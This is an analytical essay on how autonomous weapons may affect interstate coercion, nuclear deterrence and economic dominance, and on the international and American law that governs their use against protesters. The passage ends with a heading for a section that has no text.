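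In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2018) had national security professionals play out a crisis in which another country had shot down an American military aircraft. Some groups learned that the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone, but the scenarios were otherwise identical. The results supported his argument that drones make states use force more often but also help keep crises from escalating.

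Recent events fit this pattern. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but they intercepted three Russian fighter jets over Estonia without shooting them down, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Lin-Greenberg also points to 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between the two countries' leaders collapsed. He thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone.

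This is reassuring for two strong countries that want to avoid a war, but less so for a weak one, because a powerful neighbour can keep attacking it at little risk if drone attacks rarely escalate. Lin-Greenberg warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who see drones as low-risk get into more confrontations. His evidence also comes from drones with human operators, and he leaves open what effect greater autonomy would have. An autonomous weapon might not hold fire when a crisis becomes dangerous, as a human operator can.

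### Are cheap threats believable?

A state that wants to dominate others would usually prefer to threaten them, because a successful threat gets it what it wants without a war. But a government that would never carry out its threat also gains if the target gives in, so the target has to judge whether the threat is a bluff.

Governments traditionally deal with this by taking steps that a bluffer would avoid. They may mobilise an army, which costs money whether or not there is a war. They may also make a public promise that would be humiliating to break, or station a small "tripwire" force near the border. Such a force could not stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would probably draw their country into the war.

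Autonomous weapons make this kind of signal harder to send, because a government would lose little by moving drones to the border even if it had no intention of fighting. Sterbenz and Trager argue that this matters little when a strong state threatens a weak one. The weak state knows that the strong one would also lose little by carrying out the threat, so it has good reason to believe it. But moving drones towards a nuclear power would be almost no evidence that a government was willing to risk a nuclear war. Sterbenz and Trager expect states to keep putting soldiers in danger to show that they are willing to fight, and think that this will become a stronger signal as it becomes rarer.

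Very strong states also have difficulty using diplomacy to convince others that their demands are serious, a problem known as "Goliath's Curse". They risk little by demanding something they hardly want, while a weak state's demand is convincing partly because making it is risky. Sterbenz and Trager expect very strong states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. This can cause wars, because the strong state has to attack when defied to protect that reputation, and the weak state may resist to avoid inviting further demands. With cheap weapons, strong states may also enter disputes that were previously too minor to be worth a fight.

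There is little direct evidence on how targets react. For *Cheap fights, credible threats*, the political scientist Amy Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed. This suggests that a threat can be credible even if it is not costly to the state making it. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she says that drones can impose "vanishingly low costs" on a state that threatens a target without drones, but she expects other countries to develop countermeasures.

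Grieco and Hutto are more doubtful about using drones for coercion. They argue that drones make it harder to send both clear threats and assurances of restraint, according to the Atlantic Council's summary, *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). A government will give in only if it believes that doing so will spare it, and a neighbour that can watch it constantly and strike without risk may struggle to convince it of that. Drones may therefore be more useful for punishing a country than for making it obey.

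### Do insecure rulers attack their neighbours?

According to the theory of *diversionary war*, leaders in trouble at home use force abroad to protect their position. The idea is at least as old as Shakespeare's Henry IV, who advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels". If the theory were correct, an insecure ruler who acquired autonomous weapons would be especially dangerous to his neighbours.

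Some evidence supports the idea that rulers at risk of a coup start foreign disputes to protect themselves. Using global data from 1962 to 2000, Powell (2014) found in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that governments at greater risk of a coup started more military disputes. Arbatli and Arbatli found in *External threats and political survival* that a country in a military confrontation with another state was about 60 per cent less likely to experience a coup attempt soon afterwards. A foreign quarrel may protect a ruler by keeping officers busy or making a coup look like treason. But rulers may also avoid confrontations when they think a coup is imminent, which would make confrontations look more protective than they are.

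However, some research finds that leaders are more likely to start a crisis when they are secure in office. Pickering and Kisangani expected single-party states to be the most likely to use force in an economic crisis but, according to Powell, did not find robust support for this. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, surveyed people in China using material about the coronavirus and the economic slowdown. In hundreds of versions of the analysis, they found no sign that discontent at home led people to want a more aggressive foreign policy.

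These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different audiences. Alkon and Logan studied the general public, while a ruler who fears a coup has to influence his officers. A dictator also has more reason than an elected prime minister to gamble on a war, because he may go to prison or die if he loses power in a coup, while a prime minister who loses an election can retire.

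The type of regime matters too. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that elites can hold a dictator to account for his foreign policy in some regimes but not in others. She found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more warlike than democracies. Military juntas were more warlike because officers are readier to use force. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove a personalist ruler, and the people who become personalist rulers also tend to be readier to use force. Saddam Hussein, whom Weeks gives as an example, invaded both Iran and Kuwait.

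If autonomous weapons protected a ruler from his officers, he would have less need to distract them with a foreign quarrel, but his army might also become much better at fighting. Powell found that coup-prone governments started fewer disputes when they did more counterbalancing, which means setting up rival forces to check each other. One likely reason is that rival forces fight badly together. The air force of Zaire's dictator Mobutu accidentally bombed its own troops, and Muammar Qaddafi kept moving his commanders around while Libya was at war with Chad. Software could coordinate drones without giving officers a chance to plot, so a ruler could have an effective army that was also less of a threat to him.

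It is uncertain which effect would be stronger. For personalist rulers it would probably be the second. Weeks argues that these rulers are dangerous because they face few restraints, and a ruler who no longer feared his officers would face even fewer.

### Why automate nuclear retaliation?

A country's nuclear weapons can deter an attack only if enough of them, and someone able to launch them, would survive a first strike. Sterbenz and Trager warn that fast autonomous weapons could make a disabling first strike more attractive. A government that feared such a strike might want weapons that could retaliate even after the government itself had been destroyed.

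The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

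An insecure ruler has an extra reason to remove that person. If he lets officers launch without him, he gives them enormous power, and if he doesn't, an enemy may be able to disarm his country by killing him. A fully automated system would seem to solve this version of the guardianship dilemma.

The same ruler would also risk a coup setting off automatic retaliation, because people who stage a coup often cut the leader's communications. Lost communications alone could not have triggered Perimeter, which also needed evidence of a nuclear explosion. But a swarm of drones could kill a government without leaving any radiation. A system designed to retaliate against such a strike would need some other way to tell it from a coup, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

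Automation could also make an aggressor's nuclear threats more convincing. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would not take that into account unless somebody programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the tactic to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

They tested this in experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, and some an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones, and people were more willing to give in to them. There was some evidence,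 though inconsistent, that automation made the threats even more credible or effective.

The automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with a vague threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when the threat was automated, though members of parliament did not. The results still suggest that a reckless government could see some advantage in automation, although answers to an imaginary scenario are only a rough guide to how a cabinet would behave.

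In a crisis, an automated deterrent would discourage an enemy from trying to win by killing the leadership, but it would also leave less time to correct a mistake. If such a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of launching by accident, the risk over 50 years would be almost 5 per cent. If two rivals each had one, the combined risk would be almost 10 per cent, even if neither system could set off the other. Sterbenz and Trager illustrate the danger of such interactions with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and sent American share prices plunging. They also recognise that machines do not panic and could prevent some human errors. That is a good argument for using machines to check warnings, but a weaker one for letting them launch weapons.

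States can automate far less dangerous signals. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) suggests using laws or algorithms to assess how much a state cares about a dispute and trigger visible, costly steps to match. These steps might show the state's true resolve, but only if the other side believed that the leader could not secretly adjust the algorithm.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

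A state could also come to dominate the rest simply by becoming much richer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. The paper argues that progress will speed up enormously once the AI total catches up with the human one.

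*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. At that speed, a rival would have very little time to respond to a new weapon.

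Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. Today, if two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. Forethought uses the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of growth.

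Suppose that growth rates rise in proportion to output, and that one country starts with an output of 4 and grows by 4 per cent in its first year, while another starts with 2 and grows by 2 per cent. The first country's output is twice the second's at the start, six times after 20 years and 26 times after 24. The formula gives the first country infinite output in year 25, so it can describe only a period of acceleration that ends when technology or resources reach their limits. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

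Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade grow together. Forethought argues that the leader would need more than half of the world's output, alone or with allies. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country can make everything it needs, but a government might accept a brief loss if it expected its economy to double within a year.

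The most serious obstacle is that other countries can copy the leader. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. American AI would also be most valuable where it could direct workers and factories. Most of these are abroad, so many of the new robots would end up in other countries. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized power inside the leading country might make that effort.

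American policy could both widen and narrow the gap in AI between the United States and other countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. One of its methods is to export the technology, which brings in money and influence but also helps other countries keep up.

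### Why technology might spread too fast

Michael Horowitz, who expects armies to copy commercial AI quickly, is much more doubtful that the first country to master the technology will keep its advantage. He adds in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that simply knowing a rival has built an algorithm for some task helps others build their own.

The hardware in autonomous weapons supports his view. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms, needs a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls applied only to chips at least 48 times as powerful. Restricting the best chips may slow a rival's most advanced AI research but will do little to stop the rival from building drones.

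The country that invents a technology also may not be the one that uses it best. The British navy led the world in battleships, and when it built the first aircraft carrier in 1918, it saw the ship mainly as a way to find targets for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and overtook the British. Horowitz thinks the United States could make the same mistake with AI. For example, an air force run by pilots may be reluctant to replace expensive fighters with swarms of cheap drones.

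Besides secret military systems, Horowitz makes an exception for artificial general intelligence, which could work in many fields and write other algorithms. He thinks it would give its inventor a substantial advantage. He and Forethought are therefore largely forecasting different things, because he is mostly writing about AI that does particular tasks and Forethought about AI that does nearly all tasks.

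They would still disagree about how long copying takes when AI does the research. One reader of Forethought's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would largely stop once no human employees knew the secrets. That seems too confident, since companies would still sell products that others could take apart. But even quick copying might leave a rival far behind if growth were fast. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If their economies double every 30 years, the leader's is about 1 per cent larger. If they double every year, it is 41 per cent larger, and if they double every month, it is 64 times as large. A lag of some months, like that of the best Chinese models, matters little at today's rate of growth but would matter enormously if economies doubled every month.

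Rivals who believed the forecast would also have a reason to attack before the gap became too wide. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could reassure its rivals through diplomacy, changes to its AI systems and new institutions. It concludes that probably no single measure would be enough, though several together might be. Reassurance is difficult because a state can honestly promise restraint today and change its aims once nobody can stop it.

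### How far will armies automate?

The sociologist Anthony King concludes that AI is more likely to assist soldiers than to replace them, according to a review of his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War* in *India's World*. He interviewed 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies, including in the United States and Britain. He argues that current AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but that it is narrow and cannot reinterpret an ambiguous situation, and that in war the enemy also tampers with the data. In Ukraine and in Israel's operations, algorithms help to gather intelligence, plan and choose targets, but people keep the final authority.

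His account is a good guide to what these institutions do and want now. It is less reliable as a forecast, because AI is already less narrow than the systems he describes, and because people who work in an army may underestimate how far a war could push it to automate. We also learn little from his interviews about personalist rulers, who may trust their officers less than they trust a machine.

King's doubts count most against automated nuclear launch and wars that machines plan and run. They hardly affect the argument about the cost of war, because a president can keep every important decision and still send drones instead of soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that even "final authority" can mean little more than pressing a button if the person has almost no idea why the machine chose the target.

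Conquering a state would require much more automation than threatening or punishing it. A foreign occupier would still need human soldiers to guard buildings, search houses and deal with hostile crowds, just as governments that have used drones against gangs and rebels have needed them. Deaths among the occupier's soldiers would do much of the political damage that using drones had avoided.

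## What law restrains a government from using autonomous weapons on its own people?

International law forbids governments from shooting peaceful demonstrators with any weapon. But no treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the main talks on a possible treaty concern war rather than policing. National law can be stricter, but in the United States the most direct rule on these weapons is a Pentagon policy, which the executive can change without Congress's approval.

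### Which law applies?

Human rights law applies at all times. Its main treaty on this subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, prohibits arbitrary killing and does not let governments suspend that prohibition in an emergency. The law of armed conflict applies only during a war. To decide whether fighting inside a country counts as a war, international courts look at how intense the violence is and whether the government faces an organised armed group, so even a deadly riot does not qualify.

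In a civil war, human rights law and the law of armed conflict both apply, but the law of armed conflict determines which killings in the fighting are arbitrary, as Human Rights Watch explains in its 2025 report. This gives a government much more freedom to kill. Soldiers may shoot an enemy fighter who is asleep, whereas police may shoot only to protect life. A ruler therefore has a reason to describe a protest movement as an armed rebellion. Calling demonstrators terrorists does not change which law applies, because that depends on the facts, but at first the government itself decides what the facts are.

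Haiti's drone strikes have killed more than 1,200 people. If the fight against the gangs is an armed conflict, many of the dead may have been lawful targets. If it is policing, the government has to justify each death by showing there was an immediate threat to somebody's life, which would be very hard to do for gang members attending a party.

China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined it. Customary law still forbids these governments to kill people arbitrarily, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, does not review their conduct.

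### An armed robot faces a crowd

Suppose a government places a robot with a machine gun between its parliament and a crowd of 5,000 people. Software determines when the robot fires. Most of the crowd is chanting, about fifty people are throwing stones, and one man draws a pistol.

In peacetime, UN policing standards adopted in 1979 and 1990 apply to the robot. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. The robot may not fire at the people chanting. It may fire at a stone-thrower only if he is about to kill or seriously injure somebody and lesser force would not stop him. It may shoot the man with the pistol if he is about to shoot a person. If he shoots only at the robot and nobody is near it, the robot may not kill him, because no life is in danger. A policeman in its place could fire in self-defence, so the robot has fewer lawful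 reasons to kill than he does.

If the country is in a civil war and the man with the pistol belongs to a rebel army, the robot may attack him even when he is not threatening anyone. It may not attack the demonstrators, who are still civilians, and it must hold its fire if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. The law sets no numerical limit. Killing thirty demonstrators to reach one ordinary rebel would clearly be excessive, but an officer might try to justify several deaths if the man commanded the rebel army.

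| | Policing | Fighting in a civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the robot kill? | Somebody about to kill or seriously injure a person | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Must it try milder means first? | Yes | Usually not |
| How much harm to bystanders is lawful? | As little as possible | No more than is proportionate to the military gain |
| May it kill somebody who attacks only the robot? | No | Yes |

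A war in one part of a country does not by itself make protesters in another part lawful targets. This applied to the protesters whom Myanmar's military bombed from a paraglider at an evening demonstration in 2025.

The Human Rights Committee also addressed autonomous weapons directly in 2020, stating that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force on a crowd without meaningful human intervention once deployed "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". In 2016, two UN special rapporteurs wrote that police officers must stay personally in control of the release of force. On this view, using such a weapon to police a crowd in front of parliament is unlawful in peacetime even if the weapon never makes a mistake.

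The committee's rule is an authoritative interpretation of the covenant rather than a treaty, so a government can dispute it. It concerns lethal force, so it does not clearly cover a drone that decides by itself where to drop tear gas. It also does not cover a robot with a loyal operator who approves every shot. Other rules would make most of those shots illegal, but armies and police broke those same rules with rifles in 1989 and 2021.

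### Could better machines obey the law?

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate six obligations and principles of human rights law. The right to privacy matters while companies develop the weapons, because training them would probably require mass surveillance. The rights to life and peaceful assembly concern the use of force, and the right to a remedy matters after an attack. Human dignity and non-discrimination apply at all of these stages.

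Much of the argument about force depends on the limits of machines. Demonstrators push and shove without being violent, and some carry helmets, gas masks or mock weapons. A peaceful march can meet violent counter-protesters, and the software would have to identify who attacked whom. Fear of a robot may also make a person behave oddly, and the software could wrongly classify that behaviour as a threat. Robots also cannot calm people down by talking to them, as a good police officer can. Even if the software in the example classified each of the 5,000 people with 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would misidentify about five peaceful people as gunmen.

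Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to match human judgement here. AI has improved so quickly that this is hard to be sure of, and a ban based only on this claim would lose its justification if the claim proved wrong. The argument from dignity does not depend on it. The argument is that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, and that selecting people by their heat, weight or shape reduces them to data points, however accurate the selection is.

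Accurate weapons may make a ruler who wants to stay in power more dangerous. A robot that recognised faces perfectly could kill a protest's ten organisers and nobody else. The ruler could also attack critics away from any crowd, for example by sending a drone to a journalist's flat. Greater precision would spare the neighbours, but it would not make the attack legal. In peacetime such a killing is unlawful because the journalist threatens nobody's life. In a civil war it is usually still unlawful, because journalists and activists are civilians.

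On the right to a remedy, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, because courts could hardly convict an operator for a machine's unpredictable actions, and victims would face legal obstacles in suing the programmers. The gap is real for accidents but much narrower for a ruler who orders a massacre, because giving the order is a crime whether soldiers or machines carry it out. If the killings are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, they can be crimes against humanity even in peacetime. But prosecutors must prove that the order was given. A ruler could claim that the software malfunctioned, which would be hard to disprove if his own engineers kept the records.

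### Why the treaty talks leave out riots

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It originally covered only wars between states. In 2001 its members extended it to civil wars, but the amendment excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The members could give a new protocol a wider scope, but they have mostly discussed whether the weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict.

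A protocol with the usual scope would therefore apply to a robot on a battlefield but not to the same robot used against protesters outside parliament. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it against rioters.

A treaty limited to war could still help protesters, depending on what it banned. If it prohibited states from developing and producing autonomous weapons that target people, as Human Rights Watch proposes, a government that complied would have none to use against protesters. If it prohibited only their use in war, the government could keep a large stock of them without violating the treaty.

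The UN General Assembly can take a broader view, and more countries take part in it. In late 2023, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria and 43 other countries had sponsored, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Another resolution in December 2024 received 166 votes, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, and led to a meeting in New York in May 2025. At least two dozen states that have not joined the CCW attended, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations by a majority vote, whereas any CCW member can veto them there.

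### From a draft text to a weaker mandate

By the summer of 2026, a CCW expert group had a draft of the main elements of a possible treaty. The ICRC considered the draft strong enough to begin negotiations on, but wanted to strengthen it further. On 25 August, ICRC head Mirjana Spoljaric and UN secretary-general António Guterres warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

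JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes a push for a treaty that would prohibit weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and weapons that target people. A ruler would need the second kind against a crowd or a rival. A ban on unpredictable weapons alone would be of little use to his opponents, since he too wants weapons that behave predictably.

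In September the expert group adopted a report that the United States and Russia had greatly weakened. The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who writes about disarmament talks for Lex International, traces the changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions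 and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected, but both had been removed an hour and a half later.

The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended this as a significant step forward after more than a decade of discussion (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. That view is more convincing, because the two governments that weakened the text can do the same to the next one.

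The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia said existing law was enough, and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Accounts of the conference blame these two governments rather than China. But the ban China has long favoured is too narrow to restrict drones that a leader could recall.

The strongest supporters of a binding treaty were three Latin American countries (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three European ones (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and New Zealand. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. That is a large share of the CCW's 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the size of the majority did not matter.

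Treaty supporters have bypassed such a veto before. They negotiated bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. A treaty made in either way could cover policing from the start. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine and cluster munition bans, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

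### The United States: when may soldiers act at home?

American law restricts the use of the armed forces at home more than most countries' laws do. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, but prosecutors have almost never used the Act, and federal prosecutors work for a department that the president controls. The Act doesn't apply to the National Guard, each state's part-time force, while a governor commands it.

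The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws passed between 1792 and 1871. A president can send troops if a state asks for help against an insurrection. He can also send them without the state's consent if he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The Act does not define an insurrection, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that a similar decision, whether to call out the militia, belonged to the president alone. A president who wanted to use an automated force at home would therefore probably rely on the Act for authority.

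The Act removes the obstacle to putting armed robots in the streets, but invoking it would not let him shoot protesters. Troops sent under it must still obey the Constitution, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think he is seriously dangerous. Machines would have to meet the same standard.

Courts have recently restrained a president's use of troops inside the country. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Donald Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued. About a week later he announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. This shows that a president may comply with a court, but not how much the Insurrection Act would allow him to do, because Trump had not invoked the Act and the case did not concern it.

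### Machines without soldiers

These laws rest on the assumption that military power consists largely of soldiers. Federal law also lets the Pentagon lend equipment to civilian police, and Congress has been more careful to keep soldiers from making arrests than to keep military equipment from the police. This distinction made sense when the equipment was a lorry or a helicopter. But an autonomous weapon can do a soldier's job, so the Pentagon could lend a police agency something close to a military unit without sending any soldiers.

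Civilian agencies can also buy their own machines. Customs and Border Protection, which is not part of the armed forces, flew an unarmed Predator drone over Minneapolis during the protests of May 2020. In July 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A grand jury decided not to charge the officers who used the robot. The police were clearly protecting life, but the case also shows that American police can kill with a robot without a special law permitting it.

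### The duty to refuse

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and may be punished if they do not, but they have a duty to refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. Obedience is no defence if an ordinary person would have known that the order was illegal. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering civilians in the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, although he said he had been following orders.

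A soldier who wrongly refuses an order may go to prison, so the duty to refuse criminal orders works best when the crime is obvious. A rifleman told to fire at people holding placards can hardly misunderstand what is happening. Automation could divide the same massacre into ordinary tasks. One technician charges the drones, another marks an area on a map, and a third loads software that treats anyone inside the area after eight o'clock as hostile. Each might reasonably think his own order was lawful, and only the officer who combined the tasks would know otherwise.

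The law cannot place the duty to refuse an obviously criminal order on a machine, because courts martial try people. It could instead require the officer who launches an autonomous weapon to certify personally whom it will attack and under what legal authority. One person would then again have to agree to an obviously criminal attack, compared with about a hundred in a company of soldiers.

### A directive the Pentagon can rewrite

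The main American rules about autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It also covers non-lethal force, so the rules would apply to a robot armed with rubber bullets.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon must also break off its attack or request an operator's input if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended. It must be tested again if machine learning changes how it works. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons in addition to the normal process for buying arms.

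An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It argues that the important human decision is the one made before deployment, to authorise force. That rule is workable for a missile fired at a warship, but for weapons used on a crowd it is almost the opposite of the Human Rights Committee's rule, which requires that people be able to intervene after deployment. A president who judged it appropriate to release armed drones over a city for six hours could claim to have exercised human judgement.

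The Pentagon has also disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how strictly officials apply it.

The directive's greatest weakness as a restraint on a president is that his own administration can change it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for human judgement. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision before. Regular updates are sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but they give each administration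 a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the dangers of a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' use of judgement (Gallego, 2026). Meanwhile, Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

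Congress could turn the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June 2026, would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The president could not then remove the requirement alone, although the word "appropriate" would be as vague as before. Congress has already enacted a narrower rule, which requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it waives the directive for a weapon, and to explain why and for how long (listed in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The notice would help against a gradual erosion of the rules, but it would be far too slow to stop a president who meant to use the weapons that week.

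The limits of the law matter more now that the US government wants AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products, a demand at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic. If a contract contains no other limits, the supplier has agreed to any use that Congress has neglected to prohibit.

### Can law bind a ruler who controls its enforcers?

The most serious objection to relying on law is that a ruler who commands the police, appoints the prosecutors and ignores the courts will not enforce it against himself. Autonomous weapons strengthen this objection. In the past, a court could hope that soldiers would hesitate to act against its ruling. The ruling would have no effect on a drone unless its designers had built it to comply.

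The usual reply is that law also influences the people a ruler needs. An officer in any country who is asked to send drones against a crowd may worry that a later government will prosecute him. After German reunification, courts convicted both East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape and some of the leaders responsible for the border regime. The courts rejected the defence that East German law had allowed the shootings. Egon Krenz, who had replaced Honecker in October 1989, received a sentence of six and a half years.

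But the threat of trial deters officers best before the first massacre, because those who have already committed one have a reason to keep the ruler in power. It also deters them less if they think the regime is unlikely to fall, and a ruler with a reliable automated force may persuade them that it never will.

Clear law can also help officers predict one another's actions. In political science accounts of coups, an officer's decision depends greatly on what he expects his colleagues to do. If every officer has learned that no autonomous weapon may fire on a demonstration, then when the ruler orders one to fire, they all know at once that he has broken the rules, and each can expect some of the others to object. A standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives officers little basis for that expectation, because the ruler's lawyers can always argue that he has met it.

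Foreign suppliers are subject to laws that the ruler does not control. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its members to export weapons that they know will be used for crimes against humanity or attacks directed against civilians. A country that makes its own drones can ignore this restriction, but most governments in Africa buy theirs abroad. The treaty's effect depends on who sells them, and Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which supplied many of the drones in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan, have signed it but not ratified it.

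Allies may cut off aid or impose sanctions when a government breaks a well-known rule, but they are often less strict with a government they need. States also abandon rules they come to see as dangerous to themselves. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Any country that expected to fight an army with autonomous weapons would face similar pressure to abandon a ban on them, and it could also use the weapons it then built for the border against its own citizens.

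## Can suppliers, divided command or machines that refuse orders prevent abuse?

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's AI models after the company refused to let the military use them for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted to be free to use the models in any lawful way.

If autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might have refused abusive orders, a supplier's refusal to cooperate could partly restore that check. A government could also divide command of its automated forces among several officials, or developers could train the machines to refuse some orders. All these safeguards make a ruler depend again on people or machines that can refuse, so there will be disputes over who or what should have the right to refuse.

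### Two forbidden uses

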